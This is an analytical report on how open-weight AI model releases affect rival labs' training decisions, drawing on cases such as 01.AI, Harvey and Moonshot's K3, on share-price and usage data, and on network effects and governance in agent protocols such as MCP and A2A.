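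All of this assumes that labs want to make a profit. A lab whose founders want to build very capable AI for its own sake may train at a loss for as long as it can raise money. A government may do the same if it thinks its country is too far behind, especially if a release shows its researchers how to catch up.

### What the formal theories of openness predict

In Habibi's theory of why firms open their models, each firm compares itself against the best free model when deciding whether to pay to train a new one. The cost of training is proportional to the free model's quality, and the new model turns out between one and five times as good. When free models are poor, both small and large firms gain from training, but as free models improve, only firms with a larger share of applications do. A large firm can use a better model throughout its own products, while a small one has to recover the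 cost mainly from access fees, which the free model holds down.

This result depends on how fast training costs and profits grow as models improve. In Habibi's equations, one-period profit rises in proportion to quality raised to the power α/(1 − α), where α measures how strongly quality and computing power translate into profit. Habibi sets α at 0.45 for illustration, which makes the power about 0.82. Doubling the quality of every model then raises one-period profit by about 76% but doubles the cost of training. If α were above 0.5, profit would grow faster than cost, and better free models would not discourage training in this way.

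The theory assumes that training costs rise as free models improve, so it would fail where a release makes training cheaper for followers. It also covers only one firm with a closed model, so it cannot show how several closed labs would respond to each other. And it makes the wrong prediction for Moonshot, which trained K3 even though it owned few applications and good free models were already available.

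A rival also needs to know whether leading labs will keep releasing models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated what labs gain from openness, using data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They scored how open each model was, counted the developers who built on it each month, and calculated how much labs must value openness to have made the choices they did.

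Jamison and Yu found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that a longer-term gain makes up the difference, because outside developers produce data and find faults that help the lab improve its next model. Each additional 100 developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality on a 0-to-1 scale. If this is right, rivals should expect free models to keep coming and improving, which makes a new training run harder to justify.

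The evidence is thin, however. The quality estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models, and 100 developers is about four times the average number in those data. To calculate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu first had to assume that each new user was worth 2.5 units to the lab in the short run. They then used those costs to estimate the same quantity and got 0.03. All the models in the data had downloadable weights, so the results concern degrees of openness among open models and do not show what a lab gains by opening a closed one. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that the study also leaves out closed competitors and the decision to enter the market.

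*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a matter of degree. In this theory, an incumbent developer sells access to its model to a company that adapts it for users, and a second developer offers a competing model in the next period. Greater openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, which encourages its use, but the company can reuse some of the public information and tools if it switches to the competitor. Experience with the incumbent's model makes staying cheaper. The company stays if the benefit of that experience is at least as large as the help that openness gives the competitor.

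As learning from experience gets stronger, the best degree of openness can first fall and then rise. In one numerical example from Xu and colleagues, openness runs from 0 to 1.5. When the strength of learning is 0.1, the incumbent opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. At 0.2, it keeps the high fee but cuts openness to about 0.33 so the customer stays. At 0.25, it switches to a low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer stays even with openness at about 1.29.

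Xu and colleagues also consider a competitor that must pay a fixed cost to enter. The competitor earns more when the incumbent is more open, so the incumbent can keep it out by being less open, which is the reverse of preemption by release. With the same numbers and an entry cost of 4, entry is unprofitable at any degree of openness up to about 0.42.

This contradicts the worked example because the assumptions differ. The theory assumes that the incumbent charges for access even when its model is fully open, and that the two developers' models are equally capable from the start. There, openness makes the rival's model easier to adopt without lowering the price the rival can charge. In the worked example, the release lowers that price and does nothing to help the rival's own model. A real release lowers the price somewhat and also gives the rival's model some help.

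The theory fits a lab like Alibaba, which releases Qwen models and sells hosted access to them. It would fail for a model under the MIT licence, which lets any company host it, because competition between hosts would push the fee for access down towards the cost of running the model. The theory also leaves out research spending, so it cannot show whether a competitor would pay to pretrain a better model.

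A release therefore makes training less attractive to a rival if it reduces that rival's revenue by more than it reduces the cost of training. In the worked example, the rival loses $60 million of revenue and training costs $50 million, so the rival would be worse off than before the release even if training became free.

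## What did rival labs do after the big releases?

Rival labs have responded to open releases in five main ways: by stopping training (exit), specialising in one field, building on the released model, releasing models of their own, or bringing out better closed models. The table gives dated cases of each, with a judgement on whether an earlier release could have caused them.

| Response | Case | Date | Could a release have caused it? |
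|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 01.AI gives up very large models and moves most of its training staff to Alibaba | December 2024 to January 2025 | Not R1, which came out later |
| Exit | 01.AI bases its business on DeepSeek's models | March 2025 | Probably R1 |
| Specialisation | Baichuan concentrates on medicine | March 2025 | Unclear |
| Building on the release | Deep Cogito fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 | November 2025 | Yes |
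| Building on the release | Harvey post-trains K3 for legal work | August 2026 | Yes |
| Releasing openly in return | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Plausibly R1 |
| Releasing openly in return | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | August 2025 | Plausibly R1 |
| Racing ahead | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | K3 could have affected only the launch date |

### How 01.AI stopped pretraining

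Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to build general models. 01.AI is the clearest case of a lab leaving that field, but its exit began before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The company had announced a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud on 2 January, according to Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*. Most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure staff became Alibaba employees.

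The staff knew of the restructuring even earlier. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, Lee dates it to mid-December 2024, when both teams learned of their reassignment. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cites a harsher account from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which said that 01.AI laid off both teams in mid-December and Alibaba offered them jobs by the end of the month. Yicai's sources said that Alibaba had agreed a price for about 60 pretraining staff, but Lee denied any sale. In both accounts, Lee's and 36Kr's, the change came before R1 and even before DeepSeek published V3, the model underlying R1, in late December.

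Lee traces the decision to May and June 2024, when 01.AI cancelled Yi-X-Large, a planned successor to its largest model. In Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), he blamed limits on the chips that Chinese companies can get, funding far below that of similar American companies, and shrinking returns from larger models. However, he told 36Kr the same week that the decision did not come from doubt about scaling. He cited cost in both interviews.

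The figures support the cost explanation. Lee estimated that a start-up training very large models would spend $200 million to $300 million a year on 5,000 to 10,000 chips. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was about $14 million, so the chips alone would have cost 14 to 21 times that. The company could not have paid for such training from its sales even if no free model had existed.

Earlier open releases may still have contributed. DeepSeek's V2 set off a price war among Chinese developers in 2024, according to The Star's *Open-source models and fresh funding*. Lower prices would have made Yi-X-Large harder to pay for. Lee also had a rule that no company should insist on pretraining once its models are no better than open ones. In early January 2025 he thought Yi-Lightning, a smaller and cheaper model, still met that standard, so 01.AI kept a small training team.

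By March, 01.AI had changed course again. Lee said that demand for DeepSeek's models surged among Chinese chief executives in late January and that 01.AI had to embrace DeepSeek as "our primary bet" (The Decoder, *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*). The company stopped training its own language models and, as Zhang (2025) reports, launched a platform for running DeepSeek's V3 and R1 inside other companies. Lee now argued that only a developer with hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining.

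R1 is a good explanation for this later decision because it was released before the decision, Lee names it as the reason, and he had said beforehand what would make him stop. But 01.AI had already given up its largest models and most of the people who could build them, so the only pretraining it stopped because of R1 was what it had left.

The company survived. Huxiu's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026) puts its audited revenue for 2025 at 250 million yuan, up from a little over 100 million the year before, and its orders by May 2026 at 1.5 billion yuan. It now sells customised systems to governments and companies, plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027, and depends on other developers' open models for technical progress. The field still loses some variety in its models, because one fewer company makes its own choices about pretraining.

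### Chinese labs that kept training

In March 2025 Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive a shakeout among Chinese model makers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). His own company had just left the business, which gave him a reason to describe leaving as inevitable.

Baichuan came closest to following 01.AI. In March 2025 it dismissed its financial services team, telling the South China Morning Post that it wanted to concentrate resources on its core medical business. The Star presents this as part of the scramble after DeepSeek, but Baichuan did not give that as a reason in its statement. A company can specialise in medicine and still pretrain models, so the move does not clearly show that Baichuan stopped pretraining.

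Other start-ups raised money or opened their models:

- **Zhipu**, also known as Z.ai, announced 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) of new funding in March 2025, some of it from the city government of Hangzhou, and released an open image model the next day. Its language model GLM-4.5 followed in July.
- **MiniMax** released open models in January 2025, shortly after V3. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said that if he could start again he would have "chosen open-source from day one".
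- **StepFun** published two open models for video and speech in February 2025.
- **Moonshot** launched its K1.5 reasoning model at the same time as R1, so it must have developed K1.5 independently. It opened some of its technical methods in February and the weights of Kimi K2 in July.

Larger companies also became more open. Baidu's releases on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, rose from none in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- to ninefold, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026). These figures overstate how many new models each company pretrained, because developers often publish one model in several sizes and formats.

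DeepSeek is a plausible cause of this shift because several companies that had kept their models mostly closed changed policy within months of one another, and R1 had just shown how much attention an open model could win. But MiniMax opened its models before R1 came out. Companies may also have trained their models long before deciding to publish the weights, so the releases are better evidence that DeepSeek changed whether labs published their models than that it changed how many they trained.

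Lee's forecast has so far been wrong. Moonshot, which he had left off his list, released K3 eighteen months after R1. Zhipu and MiniMax also kept releasing models and listed their shares in Hong Kong. Moonshot became a leading lab even though R1 had overshadowed it, which one would not have expected from Lee's argument or a simple theory of preemption.

### Companies that built on a release

The American start-up Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1 in November 2025. Hugging Face describes it as the leading American open-weight model of the time, but Deep Cogito made it by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 rather than pretraining a new model.

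Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, is a better-documented case. It had built its product on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, and OpenAI is one of its investors. As its customers used AI agents more, its bills from the closed labs grew. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, so the direct cost of providing the service rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 per dollar of revenue.

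In August, Harvey launched a research preview of Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had post-trained with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Harvey gave the model about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a client's documents and a request like one from a senior lawyer. Another AI model, Kimi 2.6, scored each answer against criteria from experts, and the training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. Harvey left K3's original weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added weights.

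Training used about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months, or roughly 220,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per processor-hour, that is about $1.1 million, excluding staff, expert-written data and failed experiments. Even several times that amount would be far less than the $200 million or more a year that Lee thought very large models required.

Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as K3 on Harvey's own legal benchmark, a gain of 9 percentage points, which implies that K3 completed about one task in ten and Tenet about one in five. Tenet ranked second overall on that benchmark and first on a related one for contracts, where it gained only 2 points over K3. It also beat K3 on legal tests from two other companies.

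According to Constantin, Harvey's gross margin became positive after it launched Tenet and made other changes to how it used AI. Nobody has published how much of the improvement came from Tenet. Harvey has not stopped using closed models entirely. In a slide shown to investors, Anthropic pointed out that Harvey still needed Claude Opus for its hardest work.

K3's release led Harvey to start training models. Harvey was a customer of the leading labs and had never trained a general model, so the release did not cause it to exit. Abridge is also building a medical model on Nvidia's open weights, and the customer-service company Decagon sends 80% of queries to its own models. Karim Atiyeh, a co-founder of the financial software company Ramp, said that training a model had made "absolutely no sense a year ago" but was starting to make sense.

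An open release can therefore increase the number of companies doing post-training while the number doing pretraining stays the same or falls. Those companies also don't all have to depend on one release. Besides K3, Harvey post-trained GLM-5.2 to review documents and a smaller Qwen model to search a law firm's past work.

### How American labs responded

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as American companies' responses to competition from open models. Only gpt-oss fits the timing well. Google had been publishing Gemma models since February 2024, almost a year before R1, so R1 may have encouraged Google to continue but cannot explain why it started. The evidence is stronger for Meta, because Zuckerberg presented the opening of Muse Spark as a response to Chinese models.

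After K3 came out, closed labs released better models. Within days, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which moved to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, above K3. Google released several models, including the fast and efficient Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Nobody can train a frontier model in a few days, so K3 could have led Anthropic to launch Opus 5 sooner but not to build it. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs keep finished models in reserve to respond to rivals' releases, but found no public evidence for it. Labs that release models every few months will also often launch one soon after a competitor does by coincidence.

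Showing that a release made a rival lab race ahead would require evidence that the lab changed its research plans or spending afterwards. The best evidence so far is indirect. Raschka's figures from early December 2026 put the best open-weight model about three months behind the closed frontier, so the closed labs had kept a lead, but they might have kept it without any pressure from K3.

### How share prices moved

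Share prices show how investors expected a release to affect rivals' profits. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared price changes around the releases of R1 and K3. For each release, he chose a short window based on market commentary and measured the change in closing price from its first day to its last.

The windows differ because the market reacted at different speeds. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and data on its adoption had spread. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026 and prices moved at once, so its window runs from 15 to 17 July. The table lists the largest falls around K3 first.

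| | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | none | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | none | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
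| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The broad American stock indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3. The companies that lost the most were Nvidia and other chip firms after R1, and two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, after K3.

Taboga explains the difference by what each release showed about costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips. K3 cost $15 per million tokens, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many tokens per task. Running the Artificial Analysis test suite on K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.4 times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 therefore seemed to be another strong competitor at existing prices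 rather than a sign that AI could be made more cheaply.

That competitor threatened Zhipu and MiniMax most directly. GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived, and MiniMax's M3 had been the only open one that accepted images and video directly. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they can profit from AI through other businesses, and their shares barely fell or rose. Taboga concludes that a company's exposure depends on whether it owns complements, such as cloud servers, popular apps and customer relationships.

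This conclusion fits the five Chinese companies well but the American ones less well. Alphabet has more complements than almost any other company, yet its shares fell by more than the futures linked to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, and Taboga warns that low trading volumes may make them less informative and that their returns are not directly comparable with share returns.

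The study also cannot show that R1's release left the Chinese labs' valuations unharmed. Zhipu and MiniMax were not publicly traded in January 2025, so nobody knows how much their share prices would have fallen.

Other news also affected both windows. Taboga names three confounders:

- Companies were reporting earnings in both periods.
- Investors were revaluing semiconductor shares generally in July 2026.
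- The war between the United States and Iran was escalating again that month.

Taboga does not subtract the effects of such news or general market movements from the returns. He calls the windows' exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary and warns that the releases' effects could have been larger or smaller than the falls, since other news could have pushed prices up or down. Zhipu's loss is so large that K3 probably explains some of it, but the data cannot show how much.

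Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia lost 17% of its value after R1 on fears of weaker demand for chips, but its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. And a lower share price doesn't mean that a lab will stop training. Zhipu's shares fell by a third in two days in July 2026, but by October it had released GLM-5.3.

### Lost share in a growing market

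Usage data show whether customers left the closed labs. Taboga estimated weekly OpenRouter traffic for the closed models of four American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI).

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US labs (trillion tokens) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

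The four labs' share of total usage fell from 64% to 23%, but their own usage grew nearly fortyfold. Total usage grew more than a hundredfold, and competitors took most of the new business. When a market grows this fast, a rival lab can lose share quickly and still have more revenue each year to spend on training.

The dates in the table also weaken the case that R1 caused the loss of share. In the year after R1, the four labs' share fell by only 2 points. Almost all the decline came in the next six months, when many other open models were available. K3 cannot explain much of the decline either, because Moonshot unveiled it just four days before the table's last week began.

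Some of the traffic the four labs lost may have gone to other closed models, which Taboga's estimates do not separate from open ones. Token counts also don't measure spending. According to research that Taboga cites, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in mid-2025, and open ones cost $0.23. If those prices still held in July 2026 and all the remaining traffic went to open models, the four labs would have had 23% of the tokens but about 70% of the spending. Spending matters more than token share to a lab deciding whether it can afford another training run.

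### Who still pays for pretraining

In August 2026, American start-ups that wanted to compete with Chinese open models were struggling to raise money. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026) reports that Mark McQuade, the chief executive of Arcee AI, told the Wall Street Journal that "every tier-one VC pretty much said no". Two other American companies, Reflection AI and Poolside, were also betting that customers would want efficient open models without the political risks of Chinese ones.

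At about the same time, the investment firms Sequoia Capital and General Catalyst were funding companies that build on open models, according to Constantin. Together the reports suggest that some American investors preferred companies that use free models to companies that make them, as one would expect if free models reduce the return on pretraining. But McQuade was describing his own search for funds, and Arcee also gives its model away, so investors may have doubted that anyone could profit from free weights, whatever competitors did.

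In July 2026, days after unveiling K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion in a Hong Kong share listing. Its annual recurring revenue in June was $300 million.

Some developers can also pretrain without venture capital. Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, five months after K3, even though good free models were already available. It had sold its closed Nova models since 2024, so it was new to open weights but not to pretraining. Meta is in a similar position. If free releases mainly discourage independent start-ups, the number of open models could keep growing while big technology companies release a larger share of them.

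The evidence from the non-profit Ai2 is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down, and Lambert, who had worked there since 2023, described his own departure in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. These departures gave outsiders reason to doubt that Ai2 would keep pretraining its fully open Olmo models. But Iz Beltagy, who returned to lead research on Olmo, listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans in a statement from Ai2, and in October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models.

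Ai2 also still has funding from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science. GeekWire reported that the change of chief executive did not affect this project. Ai2 has not announced an exit, though its plans and training software are weaker evidence that it is continuing than a new pretrained model would be. Its funders do not expect a profit, so a better free model would not make Olmo pointless to them, whereas it might make Arcee's models pointless to Arcee's investors.

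### What would show that a release caused an exit

Measuring a release's effect on rivals' training requires estimating what they would have done without it. One method, difference-in-differences, compares changes at labs whose products the release could replace with changes at labs it hardly affects. Suppose the first group increases the computing power it uses for pretraining by 20% in the following year, while the second increases its by 50%. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the estimated effect of the release is to reduce the first group's growth by 30 percentage points.

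That assumption would be hard to defend for AI labs. Chinese start-ups were more exposed to DeepSeek than American labs, but they also faced chip limits and had less funding. A comparison between the two countries would attribute the effects of all these differences to R1. Comparing start-ups within China would be better, especially if some sold products that R1 could not replace, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate. An unaffected group may not even exist, since almost any lab can download a free model.

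A study of how rival labs responded would need the dates of their decisions, not of their announcements. 01.AI cancelled Yi-X-Large about seven months before its change of direction became public, and a study using press reports would have placed that decision in the same month as R1's release. Labs may also react before a release if they expect it. Private budgets, chip orders and records of planned training runs would help with both problems, but labs seldom share them.

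Researchers would also have to leave out models such as Cogito v2.1 and Tenet, which build on another lab's pretraining. Companies that never started pretraining because a free model was available are the hardest to include, since they have no cancelled project to count.

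## When does everyone settle on one model or protocol?

A lab deciding whether to adopt a rival's release also has to consider what everyone else will use. Even a good format for connecting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software) to tools is of little use if few tools support it. Economists call this a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. When network effects are strong, a market can tip, meaning a small lead in adoption grows until nearly everyone uses one standard.

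### How a small lead grows

Suppose protocol A is worth 8 to a company on its own merits and protocol B is worth 10. Each is worth another 0.1 for every percentage point of other companies that use it. If *s* percent of the others use A and the rest use B, then:

value of A = 8 + 0.1*s*

value of B = 10 + 0.1(100 − *s*)

The two are equal when *s* is 60.

| A's share | Value of A | Value of B | A newcomer chooses |
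|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 15 | B |
| 60% | 14 | 14 | Either |
| 70% | 15 | 13 | A |
| 100% | 18 | 10 | A |

Once A's share passes 60%, every newcomer picks it, which raises the share further. Each company ends up with a payoff of 18, although each would get 20 if they all used B. No company can fix this alone, because the first one to leave would drop from 18 to 10. For a company to switch first, B would have to be worth more than 18 to it even with no other users.

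Expectations can matter as much as actual market shares. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed that buyers who expect a product to win may choose it before it has any lead, which makes the expectation come true. They also found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with rivals' products, while firms with small networks tend to favor it.

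*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1985) shows when firms will leave an old standard for a better one. If all firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they all switch. If each is unsure about the others, they may all wait, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds chance by having adopters with different tastes arrive in random order. Imagine that half of them value the protocols as above and half have the opposite preference. If enough people who prefer A happen to come first and push its share above 60%, those who prefer B will choose A as well, so chance at the start can settle the outcome permanently.

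### The agent protocols

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, on 25 November 2024. Two protocols with a different purpose, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), followed within five months. Both let agents from different companies pass work to one another. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that an A2A agent publishes a card describing its skills. A second agent reads the card, sends a message and gets back either an answer or a task it can track.

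| | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Anthropic, November 2024 | Google, April 2025 | IBM, March 2025 |
| Job | Connects agents to tools and data | Connects agents to each other | Connects agents to each other |
| Move to a foundation | December 2025 | June 2025 | March 2025 |
| Outcome | Main protocol for its job | First stable version in March 2026 | Merged into A2A in August 2025 |

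MCP spread quickly, even among Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced on 26 March 2025 that it would support the protocol. By December, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* also listed Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as users.

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) provides an independent count of new MCP projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The number rose from 1,163 in February 2025 to 1,860 in March and 2,144 in April. OpenAI's announcement came too late in March to explain most of that month's rise, so OpenAI probably adopted MCP when its use was already growing. However, the count dates projects only roughly, because it uses their creation dates and developers may have added MCP later. The monthly count then levelled off until January 2026, before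 peaking at 4,026 in March.

The total depends on what counts as a serious project. Chidambaram and colleagues found 148,919 projects that matched their search terms. They kept 33,319, mainly by requiring at least three stars (a sign of other users' interest), three contributors or 50 recorded changes. Requiring all three conditions would have left only 3,703.

Other measures also show growth, though each has weaknesses. Anthropic reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits in December 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, later reported more than 110 million. Automated systems download the kits repeatedly, so these figures greatly exceed the number of developers. The foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August were 98 times their January level. It gives no absolute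 number, and OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's connections to other software during those months.

ACP lasted about five months as a separate project. Blair and Segal (2025), who led the work at IBM and Google, announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that IBM's team would wind down development and contribute its technology to A2A. IBM moved its own agent platform to A2A and took a seat on A2A's steering committee. Katz and Shapiro's theory would predict this from a firm with a small network. The two teams also avoided the waiting that Farrell and Saloner describe, because they talked and found that they wanted much the same thing.

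A2A had more than 50 supporting companies at its launch and over 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Support requires little from a company, so the number of companies using A2A may be much smaller. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) offers some evidence of real use. It describes how Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps, and says that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud services.

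MCP and A2A can both succeed because they do different jobs, so the industry seems to be settling on one protocol per job. Many jobs still have no settled protocol. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists at least half a dozen other agent protocols, including three that share the initials ACP. Forrester analyst David Mooter called the situation "a land grab". Agentic Resource Discovery, which helps agents find services, launched in summer 2026 with authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Branscombe points out that whoever controls such a protocol can influence which services are easy to find.

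### Why official backing may not be enough

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes a precedent from the early internet, when TCP/IP, the protocols that still carry internet traffic, beat a rival called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). OSI had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large vendors such as IBM. But its committees wrote complete specifications before working versions existed, while universities were already using TCP/IP. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees coordinated their work by email over TCP/IP.

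The network of users that helps a protocol become dominant also makes the protocol hard to improve. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted form by default. Encryption required certificates that were expensive and hard to set up, so many smaller sites went without them, with little direct harm to themselves. According to Bucknall and colleagues, adoption became widespread only after a non-profit project made certificates free and easy to get, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites. In the worked example, each of these steps would raise the value of B or lower the value of A until companies could switch alone without losing out.

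MCP already has a small version of the same problem. Its 2025 specification included a method for agents to register with a tool's server, and one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found flaws in how 96.6% of the tested servers used it. MCP's maintainers introduced a replacement that November but kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. The study covered only remote servers that control access, and Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that MCP as a whole is less secure than it would otherwise have been.

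### Who controls a shared standard

A company that adopts a competitor's protocol risks the competitor later changing the protocol to suit its own interests. Moving the protocol to a foundation is meant to reduce that risk. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250. By October, it had 305.

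Most of those members have little say. Eight companies each appoint one person to the governing board: Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter caps this top tier at eight, and the next tier of members shares a single seat. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. Two lead maintainers have the final say on MCP's design. They are appointed for life, and contributors cannot remove them.

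When Anthropic donated MCP, it said the protocol's governance model would "remain unchanged". Defenders of the maintainers can argue that a young protocol needs a few people with a consistent plan, and that unhappy developers can copy the code and start their own version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a copy could compete now, partly because the companies most able to support one already support MCP. They claim that the rules leave room for the maintainers to abuse their power, not that anyone is doing so.

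PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build neural networks, offers better evidence of what happens when control changes. Meta developed PyTorch and made it open source years before handing it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Other companies could use the code freely before and after the handover, so only control changed. The handover also surprised outside developers, so they probably had not changed their plans in advance.

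*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) tracked 4,138 people who contributed code between April 2020 and September 2023. It used difference-in-differences to compare changes in contributions from employees of large outside firms, Meta employees and occasional contributors. Participation by the outside firms rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's rose at first and then fell, so the total number of contributors increased only slightly.

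All of the increase in outside contributions came from chip makers. A chip maker has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its processors, and that work loses its value if PyTorch changes in a way that favours someone else's chips. Economists call this a hold-up problem. App developers and cloud companies contribute mainly to improve PyTorch for their own use, so they had less to fear from Meta, and their participation did not change. The result held when Yue and Nagle added a comparison with TensorFlow, a similar framework that Google controls.

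The increase was small in absolute terms. Employees of the 72 main outside firms made about 7% of recorded code changes, while Meta's made over 70%. If code changes rose in proportion to participation, a 25% rise in the outside firms' participation would add less than 2% to the total, and a drop of less than 3% in Meta's code changes would offset it. A foundation can therefore broaden participation without increasing the total work done. Nagle's laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation, which Yue and Nagle say had no role in the study.

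MCP may not repeat PyTorch's experience, because its donation changed less. Both projects kept their technical leaders, but a large majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove its lead maintainer, and PyTorch's foundation gives smaller members seats on the board. In *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, Boysel (2026) found that work on MCP is spread across more organisations than work on many popular agent projects outside MCP's foundation. That foundation published the report, which compares projects at one point in time, so MCP may have had many contributors before Anthropic donated it.

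### Why models are easier to replace

A company can usually replace one open-weight model with another much faster than it can replace a protocol. Models take in text and return text, and many hosting services accept requests for different models in the same format. A user also gains little directly from others choosing the same model. Suppose that in the worked example each percentage point of other users adds only 0.01 to a model's value. Then A is worth 9 even if everyone uses it, and the next company to compare the two will choose B, which is worth 10 with no other users.

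Many developers also use several models at once. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50% of respondents used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. A developer who already runs two models can shift work between them without abandoning either.

Some investments tie a company to one model. The added weights that Harvey trained for legal work fit only Kimi K3. If Harvey switched models, it would have to repeat the training, but it could reuse its practice tasks and scoring criteria, which are probably harder to replace. Models also increasingly work inside a larger system of tools and interfaces. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that closed labs have an advantage here because they can design all the parts together, so customers may become attached to the system even if they could easily replace the weights.

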